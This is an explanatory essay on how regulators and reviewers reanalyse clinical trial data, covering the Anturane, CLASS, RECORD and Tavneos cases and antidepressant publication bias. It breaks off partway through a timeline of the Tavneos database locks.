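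In *Evaluation of the Inclusion of Studies Identified by the FDA as Having Falsified Data in the Results of Meta-analyses*, Garmendia and colleagues (2019) examined how one of these trials, ARISTOTLE, affected meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. They recalculated 22 meta-analyses without it, and almost half of the individual results changed enough to alter the conclusion. This overstates the harm because they removed all 18,201 patients, not just those at the suspect sites, though outsiders without patient-level data had no better option.

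### Looking for invented data with statistics

Inspectors can visit so few sites that it would help if software could identify forgers from the submitted data. People are bad at inventing data that look random, and there are several ways to detect their attempts.

One way to detect invented data is to look at the last digits of measurements. If a site takes 200 blood pressure readings with an electronic monitor, about 20 should end in each digit. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2, so 45 readings ending in 7 would be almost six standard deviations above the expected number. Another way is to look at how much patients differ, because forgers tend to invent typical patients and leave out the extremes. Invented records may also have too few missed visits, or blood test results that don't rise and fall together as they do in real people.

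In *Are these data real?*, Al-Marzouki and colleagues (2005) compared a suspect diet trial with a drug trial that nobody doubted. In the diet trial, the two groups differed before treatment by far more than randomization could explain, and the last digits of the measurements followed odd patterns. The researchers concluded that someone had fabricated or falsified the diet trial's data.

Honest sites can also fail these tests. A nurse who reads blood pressure from a dial will often round to the nearest ten, and a clinic that treats only elderly women will have unusually similar patients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites invent data, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 8 sites that invent data and about 50 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven will be right. A flag is therefore useful for choosing where to send an inspector, but it is far too unreliable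 to justify excluding a site.

They also need a lot of data. Losing none of 400 patients was a clear warning sign in Gadsden, but an honest site with ten patients would lose none about three times in four. A doctor who copies real patients' records and changes a few values will also keep the natural spread and the links between blood tests, and may pass every check until someone asks to see the charts.

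## How a review reversed the Anturane trial's result

The FDA rejected the result of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial in 1980 because the company behind the trial had left some deaths out of its analysis and given doubtful causes for others. The deaths were real, two universities had checked the data, and nobody seems to have suspected the company of inventing patients. In *Data Quality*, a 2018 talk, Robert Temple described the trial as a model case of how bias can enter a study. Temple was the FDA physician who audited the deaths, so he was a party to the dispute.

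### A gout drug for heart patients

Sulfinpyrazone, sold as Anturane by the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, was a gout drug. It also made platelets, the blood cells that start clots, survive longer, so it seemed it might prevent second heart attacks. In September 1975 the company began enrolling patients aged 45 to 70 who had had a heart attack 25 to 35 days earlier. It eventually enrolled about 1,600, and gave about half the drug and half a placebo. Sulfinpyrazone lowers uric acid, so an ordinary blood test could have revealed who was taking it, and the company therefore hid those results.

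The trial was one of the first large mortality studies run by a drug company. Its organizers discussed whether to count sudden deaths, which they did not expect the drug to prevent, and chose all cardiovascular deaths as the endpoint.

In July 1977, after following patients for an average of 8.4 months, the organizers looked at the results. Cardiac deaths were 48.5% lower on the drug (p = 0.018), and almost all of the difference came from sudden deaths. Temple thought an early look could be reasonable, but nobody had planned this one or corrected the p-value for it. He also found it odd that in about 1976, when the trial was still blinded, someone had asked the FDA about stopping it early.

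The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the interim result in February 1978, with an editorial. The organizers told the patients about the result and asked for their consent again. All of them agreed to stay, and the trial continued until July. Ciba-Geigy applied for approval that year, but the FDA's advisory committee wanted to see the results of the finished trial.

In the final results, 62 placebo patients and 43 sulfinpyrazone patients had died of heart disease (p = 0.058), a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drug did not reduce second heart attacks. Sudden deaths during the first six months differed strikingly, with 24 on placebo and 6 on the drug. In November 1979 the committee recommended approval for preventing those deaths, although the trial's planned endpoint was much broader.

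The journal printed the final report in January 1980, again with a supportive editorial. In March the head of the FDA's drug bureau, J. Richard Crout, gave the reviewers four weeks to decide, because a drug that prevented sudden death would be important. They turned it down after six weeks.

### The deaths that left the count

The company excluded two groups of deaths from its counts of 62 and 43. The first fell under a seven-day rule. The drug was thought to need a week to affect platelets and to stop working a week after the last dose, so the analysis ignored deaths in the first seven days of treatment and deaths more than seven days after a patient stopped. Temple considered the rule controversial but not critical, since it removed 19 placebo deaths and 14 sulfinpyrazone deaths.

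The second group was much smaller but more damaging. After nine patients died, the organizers removed them from the trial, saying they had been ineligible or had not taken their medicine reliably. Eight had been on sulfinpyrazone and one on placebo.

| Cardiac deaths counted | Placebo | Sulfinpyrazone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the company presented them | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| Plus the nine patients removed after death | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
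| Plus deaths in the first seven days of treatment | 69 | 55 | 0.2 |
| Plus deaths more than seven days after stopping | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

The drug group still had fewer deaths in every row, so the table doesn't show that sulfinpyrazone was useless. But eight patients, about 1% of the drug group, had turned an unremarkable difference into a nearly significant one.

Three of the nine excluded patients, one on placebo and two on sulfinpyrazone, had not taken their tablets. Unused medicine was found in their rooms. One of the three had already died by the time of the 1978 report, which did not list the death as an exclusion. The other six, all on sulfinpyrazone, had another illness, had entered the trial more than 35 days after their heart attack, or were ineligible for some other reason. Temple called the exclusions "to be blunt, ridiculous."

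Late entry is the most defensible of these reasons, because the drug can't affect it. Excluding every late entrant would have been fair if the company had done it without knowing who was on the drug or who had died. But a death draws attention to a patient's file. If staff check the files of patients who died more closely than the rest, they will find more reasons to exclude those patients, and if they also know who took the drug, they can choose which reasons to act on. Temple couldn't establish whether whoever made these decisions was blinded. If the nine removals had fallen on the two groups by chance, at least eight would have been drug patients only about 2% of the time.

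Statisticians had a rule for excluding patients long before the Anturane trial began. *Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received* (Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports that the British statistician Peter Armitage told a conference in Vienna in 1959 that exclusion is safe only if the mishap that prompts it could happen equally easily in each group. His example was a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for cancer. Surgeons may find during an operation that a tumor is inoperable, but nobody would discover this in the radiotherapy group. Excluding the inoperable patients would therefore remove the sickest people from the surgical group only.

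Excluding people who don't take their medicine causes the same bias as excluding people who quit. In the Coronary Drug Project, an earlier heart trial, patients who took their tablets reliably lived longer even when the tablets were placebos.

Chalmers and colleagues use a trial that compared bypass surgery with medicine to show how large this effect can be. After two years, 7.8% of the patients assigned to medicine had died, compared with 5.3% of those assigned to surgery (p = 0.17). Counting only patients who got their assigned treatment changes the rates to 8.4% and 4.1% (p = 0.018). Grouping all patients by the treatment they received gives 9.5% and 4.1% (p = 0.003).

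### What counted as a sudden death

The advisory committee had relied on the causes of death, which the company sorted into three categories. A death was *sudden* if it came within 60 minutes of the first symptoms or if nobody saw it, unless an autopsy showed a heart attack. A death was classed as *heart attack* if two of the patient's history, blood enzymes and heart tracing supported that diagnosis. All remaining deaths were classed as *other*.

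These definitions left some deaths hard to classify. If a man died at home after 61 minutes of chest pain, he had survived too long for his death to count as sudden, and without a hospital visit or an autopsy there was little evidence of a heart attack. The protocol also gave no guidance on how to interpret an autopsy.

Sorting deaths this way can make a drug look effective even if it saves no one. If a doctor moves five deaths in the drug group from "sudden" to "other", the drug appears to prevent sudden death, although the same number of people have died.

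The FDA became suspicious when the National Institutes of Health mentioned that one patient's cause of death had changed. Temple wrote that until then he had no idea the recorded causes of death were so unstable. The FDA could not resolve this from the application, which contained typed copies of the case report forms and none of the terminal-event forms, on which the trial's doctors had described each patient's final hours. John Harter, an FDA reviewer, demanded the handwritten originals and the missing forms.

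According to the forms, local doctors had thought another heart attack was the likely cause of most of the sudden deaths, but the final labels were often different. An operating committee first reviewed each death, but the company never submitted the committee's decisions, and the FDA couldn't find out who had made the final ones. A policy committee of prominent academics was reportedly blinded. An analyst who might have explained what happened died in a car accident while the FDA was uncovering the problems.

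Temple then read the descriptions for about half of the deaths, concentrating on the early sudden ones. His excerpts from the FDA's letter to the company include these two patients:

| | Patient 1330-2 | Patient 1325-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Sulfinpyrazone | Placebo |
| New heart attack during the trial | September 6, 1977 | April 3, 1976 |
| Recovery | Did well | Stormy stay in hospital |
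| Death | Found dead in bed on October 2 | Died suddenly on April 23 |
| Time since the heart attack | 26 days | 20 days |
| Company's label | Heart attack | Sudden death |

The company had blamed an earlier heart attack for the sulfinpyrazone patient's death but not for the placebo patient's. If the two deaths had to be classified differently, the reverse would have made more sense, because the sulfinpyrazone patient had recovered for long enough to meet the trial's 25-day entry rule again and the placebo patient had not.

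The excerpts give reasons to doubt the "sudden" label for 15 patients. In seven, an autopsy found signs of a recent clot or heart attack, though one of these findings was only "possible". Others had been ill too long for their deaths to count as sudden. One placebo patient had three and a half hours of typical heart attack pain before he died, and another had been in worsening heart failure for days.

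Twelve of the 15 were on placebo. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the company had called far more placebo deaths sudden, so even random errors would mostly have been in that group. The change in the drug group is stronger evidence. By the time Temple had reviewed half of the deaths, the count of early sudden deaths was 18 on placebo and 11 on sulfinpyrazone. The drug group's count had nearly doubled, which means he had found early deaths on the drug that looked sudden but had been labeled as something else.

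If the drug had no effect on sudden death, each sudden death would be about equally likely to occur in either group. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would then occur in about one in 700 trials, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 11 in about one in four.

### Weaknesses of the FDA's audit

Temple did the audit alone and knew which patients had taken the drug, so he was open to the same bias he suspected in the company's committee. He also began with the deaths behind the company's best result, where any correction was likely to weaken it. He stopped after half of them because the finding already looked bogus to him, though an FDA reviewer would object if a company stopped checking as soon as it liked the answer.

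Some of his corrections are also debatable. The letter concedes that two of the 15 deaths may have met the company's definition of sudden death, but objects that the definition made little medical sense in those cases. It also acknowledges that the two sides might interpret an autopsy differently.

These faults matter less for the FDA's conclusion that the labels were unreliable. Temple did not try to produce a correct set of labels, and 18 against 11 was only his count when he stopped. Two qualified people had read the same forms and reached very different totals. That was enough to disqualify a claim that depended on the labels, but not to show that sulfinpyrazone had no effect on sudden death. For that, the FDA needed several doctors who didn't know which treatment each patient had received to read every file.

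The agency later got something closer to this for RECORD, a heart safety trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. An outside academic institute re-evaluated the trial under a written charter and looked for additional medical records (Lopes 2013), although the sponsor helped plan the re-evaluation.

Even a blinded panel may struggle to classify sudden cardiac deaths. In *Exploration of the precision of classifying sudden cardiac death*, Pratt, Greenway and colleagues had three heart rhythm experts apply a standard classification to deaths among 834 patients with implanted defibrillators. Pratt and colleagues argued that trials needed a more objective and precise way to identify the cause of death.

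### The case for the company's approach

Supporters of the trial argued, correctly, that counting every patient can hide a real benefit. If a drug prevents a third of deaths among patients who take it, but a fifth of those assigned to it never do, an intention-to-treat analysis will show a reduction of about 27%. Supporters also said that heart patients die of several different causes, that the mix changes in the months after an attack, and that a trial should be designed around the deaths its drug could plausibly prevent. They considered the Anturane trial an advance because it had tried to do this.

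This defense is fair for the seven-day rule, which was based on how the drug worked and removed deaths from both groups. It doesn't cover the decision to remove patients after they had died. It also fits poorly with the main claim, because the organizers had not expected to prevent sudden deaths. Temple accepted that a benefit limited to the early months was plausible, since the risk of dying is highest then, but nobody had chosen the six-month cutoff in advance.

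The best evidence for the drug came from a separate Italian trial of 727 patients, published in 1982 as *Sulphinpyrazone in post-myocardial infarction*. Over an average of 19 months, 34 placebo patients had another heart attack, compared with 15 on the drug. The Anturane Reinfarction Trial had failed to find this benefit. Sulfinpyrazone may have protected some patients, but the Italian result does not support the claim about sudden death that the FDA had rejected two years earlier.

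### What the FDA changed

When Temple arrived at the FDA in 1972, he recalled, the agency and most of the industry were "substantially clueless" about randomized trials. *Dr. Temple reflects on 30 years of improvements* (Temple 2006) gives the example of the ulcer drug cimetidine. Its maker recalculated the p-value as each patient finished and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05, and nobody at the FDA had thought about why this was wrong. In two of the studies, a few late results then pushed the p-value back above 0.05.

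Temple and a colleague, Gordon Pledger, published their criticisms of the Anturane trial in December 1980, so doctors who had read the two favorable reports could also read the objections. He traces three of the agency's habits to the case:

- The FDA prefers to count all deaths, or all cardiovascular deaths without dividing them further. It will not consider an analysis by specific cause if the people assigning the causes knew the treatments.
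- It is very reluctant to accept a result for a particular period or type of event that the analysis plan did not specify.
- It insists on an account of every randomized patient and on an intention-to-treat analysis, even if the sponsor prefers another.

Schulz and Grimes, in *Sample size slippages in randomised trials*, state the last rule as "once randomised, always analysed as assigned." Temple's version is looser. He says the FDA doesn't always insist on it, and that when a drug only relieves symptoms, reviewers almost never count results from after a patient stops treatment. But he sees hardly any reason to exclude a patient who is still on treatment, and he wants reviewers to know exactly who saw unblinded data and who decided on each exclusion.

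Researchers elsewhere have been slower to adopt the rule. Surveys around 2000 found that only about half of the trial reports in major medical journals followed it, according to Chalmers and colleagues. Many trials now report a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, often without defining the term. These trials are more likely than others to exclude patients after randomization and to have industry funding. In a comparison of 310 trials, those that departed from the standard analysis reported larger benefits.

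## Later cases in which reviewers and sponsors disagreed

Doctors could read the FDA's objections to the Anturane trial in print, but usually only the company's account of a trial reaches a journal. The FDA's reading stays in its files, so anyone who wants to know how often the two differ has to go through those files drug by drug.

### Antidepressants in FDA files and in journals

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, worked with Matthews and colleagues on *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and searched for the matching journal articles. They counted a trial as positive if the FDA's reviewers had concluded that the drug beat placebo on the protocol's primary endpoint.

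| FDA's reading | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Among the 51 trials in published articles, 48 (94%) appeared positive. Much of the gap comes from 22 unfavorable trials that were never published. Another 11 unfavorable trials were published as successes, in articles that presented some favorable result as if it were the main one. Nine of those articles left out the failed primary endpoint, and two gave it a minor place.

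The published trials implied an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. If depression scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, those are benefits of 3.3 and 2.5 points. When Turner's team pooled the FDA trials for each drug, every drug still beat placebo, so doctors were right that the drugs worked but overestimated the benefit. The team couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

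Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials positive, about the same share as before. This time the journals accurately reported seven of the 15 unfavorable trials, and the published results overstated the benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. Public registration of trials may explain some of the improvement, though four drugs are too few to be sure.

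The FDA's advantage here came mainly from access to information, much more than from better statistics. Its reviewers had the protocols, which identified the primary endpoint, and data from the trials that failed.

### Why applications fail

FDA staff have also counted the agency's reasons for turning drugs down. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined applications for 302 drugs with new active ingredients, all first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and another 71 after the company resubmitted, a median of 435 days after the first rejection. The other 80 had not been approved by mid-2013.

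The table shows the main problems with effectiveness and dose among the 151 first-time failures. A drug could have more than one.

| Problem | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the right dose | 24 (15.9%) |
| An endpoint that did not capture a meaningful benefit | 20 (13.2%) |
| Conflicting results on different endpoints | 20 (13.2%) |
| Worse results than the standard treatment | 20 (13.2%) |
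| A benefit in only some trials, sites or groups of patients | 17 (11.3%) |
| Trial patients unlike the people who would take the drug | 11 (7.3%) |

Few of these disputes are about arithmetic. A company and a reviewer can agree on every number in a trial and still disagree about whether its endpoint matters to patients. Recalculating the results helps mainly when endpoints conflict or when a benefit appears in only one group, because the company may have departed from its plan in those cases.

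Companies found doubts about effectiveness harder to resolve than doubts about safety. Of the 48 drugs whose only major problem was effectiveness, 31% eventually won approval, compared with 62% of the 39 whose only major problem was safety. In 11 applications, death rates were higher on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

Sacks and colleagues worked at the FDA and took the agency's reasons for refusing approval from its own letters and reviews. Their study is a good record of those reasons, but it can't show how often the agency was right.

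### Cancer drugs and the published record

In a more recent commentary in *JAMA Oncology*, researchers in Beijing apply Turner's point to cancer trials. They compared the published reports on three drugs with what FDA reviewers said at public advisory committee meetings, as Craven (2025) reported in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*.

FDA reviewers found signs that olaparib, a prostate cancer drug, might harm patients without a BRCA mutation. Readers could not see this in the published report, and the agency approved the drug only for patients with the mutation. In an open-label trial of the lung cancer drug sotorasib, the reviewers found that local doctors' readings of scans favored the drug and that the company had asked for scans to be read again, which changed an interim result. For ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a multiple myeloma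 treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, they found a trend toward worse survival during the first ten months.

The commentary calls this a pattern. Its three drugs had problems serious enough for a public hearing, so they can't show how common such problems are, but they are examples of what peer reviewers miss when they see only summaries. The commentary calls for regulators to publish their analyses in journals. Kesselheim told Craven that this would take staff the FDA no longer has, and that the agency held advisory meetings for only 5% to 10% of new drug approvals. Joseph Ross of Yale suggested a cheaper remedy, which was for the National Library of Medicine to index the FDA's reviews so that doctors searching for a drug would find them.

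### The second half of the CLASS trial

Ibuprofen and similar painkillers can cause bleeding stomach ulcers. Pharmacia, the maker of celecoxib (Celebrex), hoped to show that its drug caused fewer of them and to get the ulcer warning removed from the drug's label. It tested this in the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), in which 3,987 patients took celecoxib at two to four times the usual arthritis dose and 3,981 took ibuprofen or diclofenac, another older painkiller.

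*Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs* (Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2000) reported only the first six months of results. Serious ulcer complications such as bleeding, the primary endpoint, were less common with celecoxib, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Including less serious ulcers that caused symptoms made the difference significant (p = 0.02).

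Some patients had stayed in the trial for about a year, and the FDA had their data.

| Serious ulcer complications | Celecoxib | Ibuprofen or diclofenac |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 20 |
| After six months | 6 | 1 |
| Whole trial | 17 | 21 |

The FDA's reviewers concluded that CLASS had not shown fewer serious complications on celecoxib. If the drugs were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 21 would occur in about six out of ten trials. In February 2001 the advisory committee recommended keeping the ulcer warning, and the FDA kept it when it revised the label in 2002. A doctor who had co-written a favorable editorial for *JAMA* learned only later that data from a longer period existed.

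The company argued for stopping at six months because people with stomach pain tend to quit a painkiller before they develop an ulcer. If more of them quit in the comparison group, the remaining patients there are less prone to ulcers, and the older drugs look safer than they are. This is a real source of bias, but it also affected the published first half of the trial, since only 57% of the patients were still taking their assigned drug at six months. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, also pointed out that the article differed from the protocols in its outcomes, length of follow-up and analysis.

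The FDA was right about what CLASS had shown, but celecoxib may well be easier on the stomach, as the company claimed. *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues, 2016) reported a later trial of about 24,000 patients, in which those on moderate doses of celecoxib had fewer serious stomach and bowel problems than those on ibuprofen or naproxen. Every patient in the trial also received a drug to protect the stomach.

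The FDA's advisers can also miss problems. In 2005 an advisory committee recommended approving the diabetes drug muraglitazar. Outside researchers led by Steven Nissen, a heart specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, then reanalyzed the submitted trial data and found that the supporting analyses were flawed and the drug harmful, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011). In 2007 Nissen examined another diabetes drug.

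### RECORD and the reviewer who found missing heart attacks

Rosiglitazone, sold by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 Nissen combined 42 trials, most of them short, and estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% and the risk of cardiovascular death by 64%. The increase in cardiovascular deaths was not quite statistically significant.

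GSK was already running a larger trial, RECORD, at the request of European regulators. About 4,450 patients in 25 countries, none of them in the United States, took either rosiglitazone with an older diabetes drug or two older drugs together, metformin and a sulfonylurea. The trial was *open-label*, meaning that patients and their doctors knew which drugs the patients were taking, and only the committee that judged deaths and hospital stays was blinded. In 2009 the investigators reported that rosiglitazone did not increase cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays combined, but they could not rule out an increase in heart attacks.

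An event could get lost before it reached the blinded committee. A patient had to report symptoms, the local doctor had to recognize a heart attack and fill in a form, and a contractor had to turn the form into a file for the committee. Local doctors who knew which treatment a patient was getting could also have reported events in a way that favored one group.

In February 2010 the FDA said it was reviewing RECORD's primary data. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader in the division that reviews heart drugs, read 549 case report forms from 56 sites. He found missing endpoints and information, and committee decisions he disagreed with. The problems favored rosiglitazone by about four to one, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. In a dozen cases, patients on the drug seemed to have had serious heart problems that the trial never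 counted, according to a news report reposted by Psychology of Medicine (2010). Marciniak said he would have rejected the design as biased if anyone had asked him in advance.

Ellis Unger, a more senior FDA official, said the agency took these concerns very seriously but called the evidence of biased adjudication "exploratory". According to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger*, he and Marciniak also disagreed about how far a reviewer should go in analyzing a company's data.

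In July 2010, 12 members of the FDA's advisory committees voted to take rosiglitazone off the market and 17 voted to keep it with changes such as new restrictions, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. In September the FDA limited the drug to patients already taking it and to those who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs and had a medical reason to avoid pioglitazone, a similar drug. European regulators moved to take it off the market.

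Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, wrote that the evidence of harm was "not robust or consistent" but that no reliable evidence refuted it, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. The FDA therefore ordered GSK to pay for an independent readjudication of RECORD. Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's deputy commissioner, said the aim was to catch events that had never properly reached the committee, MDedge reported.

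### What the Duke readjudication found

Staff at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university research group that runs many heart trials, used a program to search the whole trial database for anything that suggested a death, heart attack or stroke. They also read the case report forms by hand and found 77 more suspected events. After removing duplicates and false leads, they had 2,210 events to judge, including many that the original committee never saw because the patient had not gone to hospital.

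The staff removed treatment information from the files. Two physicians then judged each event separately, and a panel of at least three settled disagreements. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) published the findings in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. In the table, the *hazard ratio* compares the event rates in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more events on rosiglitazone.

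| Patients with each outcome (rosiglitazone vs. older drugs) | Original committee | Hazard ratio | Duke | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 vs. 165 | 0.93 | 181 vs. 188 | 0.95 |
| Cardiovascular death (including unknown cause) | 60 vs. 71 | 0.84 | 88 vs. 96 | 0.90 |
| Heart attack | 64 vs. 56 | 1.14 | 68 vs. 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 vs. 63 | 0.72 | 50 vs. 63 | 0.79 |
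| Death from any cause | 136 vs. 157 | 0.86 | 139 vs. 160 | 0.86 |

Duke's count added four heart attack patients and three deaths to each group. If processing errors throughout the trial had favored rosiglitazone by four to one, as they did in Marciniak's sample, correcting them should have added many more heart attacks to the rosiglitazone group than to the other group.

The largest change was in cardiovascular deaths, which rose from 131 to 184. Most of the increase came from deaths with little information, which Duke's physicians were more likely than the original committee to classify as "unknown cause", a category the analysis plan counted as cardiovascular. For example, when a patient with cancer died after a long gap in the records, the original committee had usually attributed the death to the cancer. The two committees agreed on 199 (79%) of the 251 deaths that both classified.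 Careful, blinded committees can therefore disagree on about one death in five, which is a reason for caution about any result that depends on such classifications, as the Anturane claim did.

### Marciniak's reply

Marciniak rejected the new result. In 2013 he told the advisory committees that RECORD was unreliable and that the readjudication had collected little new information and was not truly independent. He also argued that Duke could not be trusted because it relied on industry money, according to NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013).

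His complaint about independence has some basis. GSK paid for the readjudication and supplied the data, and members of RECORD's steering committee helped write the article. Mahaffey had received research grants and consulting fees from GSK. Another critic argued that the company, which faced lawsuits over the drug, had every reason to provide records that would favor it, according to NEJM (2013). But Duke's physicians made all their decisions before anyone revealed the treatments, and nobody changed any afterward. To bias the outcome, GSK would have had to withhold records, and nobody seems to have shown that it did.

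His argument about the data was stronger. Duke could check whether the committee had handled reported events correctly, but it couldn't recover events that no doctor had reported. Many sites had disbanded their research teams, and some countries' rules blocked access to medical records. The search added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, or about 1%. Follow-up for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths remained incomplete for 17% of patients, or about 740 people. The two groups differed by eight patients with heart attacks. Duke's physicians judged that they had enough information to classify only 45.5% of the deaths confidently.

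Even with perfect records, RECORD would have been too small to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for heart attacks runs from 20% fewer on rosiglitazone to 59% more, which includes Nissen's estimate of 43% more. The results on deaths are more reassuring. Whether a patient has died doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, the investigators knew whether 96% of patients were alive at the end, and fewer had died on rosiglitazone. Given these results, the 2011 paper on access to trial data looks overconfident in stating as fact that the drug raises cardiovascular mortality.

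Other FDA reviewers accepted much of Marciniak's criticism of the trial but rejected his conclusion about bias. One praised Duke's work but wrote that RECORD's design "irreparably hampers" the trial's ability to settle the drug's heart risk. Preston Dunnmon, a medical reviewer in Marciniak's own division, found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes. Pink Sheet's *Avandia Trial Re-Adjudication Beyond FDA's Abilities, Agency Officials Say* reports that Temple told the committees the agency had held only part of the information needed for a readjudication.

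By the time the committees voted to loosen the restrictions, the number of Americans on rosiglitazone had fallen from about 117,000 to 3,400. The FDA did so in November 2013, saying that the readjudication gave "adequate assurance" (BioCentury, *FDA easing Avandia restrictions*, 2013). It ended the drug's remaining risk program in December 2015 (FDA, 2015).

The FDA had also ended TIDE, the trial most likely to give an answer. It was a double-blind comparison of rosiglitazone, pioglitazone and placebo, planned for 16,000 patients. Woodcock said the readjudication should provide what the agency needed. Mahaffey and colleagues disagreed, writing that only a large double-blind trial could settle the heart attack question. But Nissen had a reasonable argument against continuing TIDE. It had enrolled about 1,000 patients, and he calculated that it would take at least eight more years, during which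 some patients would be taking a drug he believed was dangerous.

### What makes a reanalysis trustworthy

Marciniak found strong bias in the trial, while the Duke team found none in the same trial. The most likely reason is that they reviewed the cases differently. Marciniak said that he had blinded his reviews, but an FDA reviewer found that he had apparently removed the treatment information from the files himself before judging them, so he may well have remembered which drug a patient took. At Duke, staff removed this information before physicians judged the files. Blinding can still fail if a file reveals the drug indirectly. For instance, rosiglitazone was known to cause heart failure, so a mention of heart failure could have suggested to a physician that the patient was taking it.

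Duke's rules were also written before the work began, and the FDA, GSK and the trial's steering committee had all commented on them. Duke applied both RECORD's original definitions and the FDA's newer ones, then published both results (0.95 and 0.97 for the combined endpoint). Some of the rules were debatable, such as counting unexplained deaths as cardiovascular, but unlike the six-month cutoff in CLASS, they were set in advance, so nobody could have chosen them for their effect on the result.

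A reanalysis also needs all the records, or a sample selected without regard to its contents. The antidepressant articles misled readers mainly because whole trials were missing, and the CLASS article did so because half of one trial was missing. Marciniak read 549 forms in a trial of about 4,450 patients. His examples were a good reason to check the remaining records, but they could not show what was in them.

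The most easily overlooked requirement is to search both groups equally hard. Suppose 100 patients in each group of a trial have heart attacks, and the trial misses ten in each. A reviewer who reads every form from the drug group but only half of those from the comparison group will find ten missed heart attacks in the first and about five in the second. The corrected count is then 100 against about 95, which makes the drug look harmful. A reviewer also needs to look for events that the trial counted by mistake, as well as those it missed. The Duke team looked for both, and added 11 heart attacks and 11 strokes and removed three heart attacks and seven strokes.

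Chance is unlikely to explain a ratio of four to one. If 50 errors fell on the two groups at random, a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 trials. Either the people running RECORD had handled events in a way that favored rosiglitazone, or Marciniak had chosen or read the forms in a way that counted against it. Duke's even split makes the second explanation more likely, at least for the events that doctors reported.

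## Tavneos and the results changed before the regulator saw them

Marciniak and the Duke physicians disagreed about RECORD, but both could check the trial's own records. FDA reviewers assessing Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels, saw only revised results. After the first analysis of the drug's main trial missed statistical significance, the company ChemoCentryx had nine patients' outcomes judged again and did not send the FDA the original results. The FDA calls this manipulation. Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, rejects that description and says ChemoCentryx was correcting mistakes.

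### The drug and the trial

In ANCA-associated vasculitis, the immune system attacks blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys and lungs. Doctors treat it with drugs that suppress the immune system, usually including steroids such as prednisone, which can cause diabetes, broken bones and depression. ChemoCentryx hoped Tavneos (avacopan) would let patients need fewer steroids.

Tavneos's pivotal trial, ADVOCATE, randomly assigned 331 patients to the drug or to gradually reduced doses of prednisone. Everyone also received other drugs that suppress the immune system. The two primary endpoints were remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. A patient was in remission if a standard score showed no active disease and the patient had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Sustained remission meant remission at both weeks with no relapse in between. In 2016 the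 FDA told ChemoCentryx that it would not consider approving Tavneos unless the drug beat prednisone on sustained remission.

A committee of doctors who did not know which treatment each patient had received used a written charter to decide who was in remission. Two of the rules were easy to misapply. Steroids taken for another illness, such as an allergic reaction, did not count against a patient, although the protocol required doctors to avoid extra steroids as far as possible. A patient who missed a scheduled visit counted as a failure unless a trial doctor had seen them on another day within a set window.

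### Two database locks

The FDA set out its case in an April 27, 2026 letter to Amgen, *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), which draws on emails and forms that Amgen had handed over. The version in the Federal Register (2026) gives the following sequence of events in 2019.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 24 | ChemoCentryx and its contractor, Medpace, review the data without knowing the treatments |
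| November 5 | First database lock and unblinding, after Medpace staff sign checklists confirming that the data are clean |
| November 8 | Pirow Bekker, the chief medical officer, receives the results: p = 0.1025 for sustained remission |
| November 9 | Bekker asks Huibin Yue, the director of biostatistics, to verify them |
| November 12 | Medpace checks the committee's decisions against the paper forms and finds no errors. An outside statistician confirms the analysis. Yue searches the unblinded data for patients with a perfect score and recent steroid use whom the committee had marked as not in remission |
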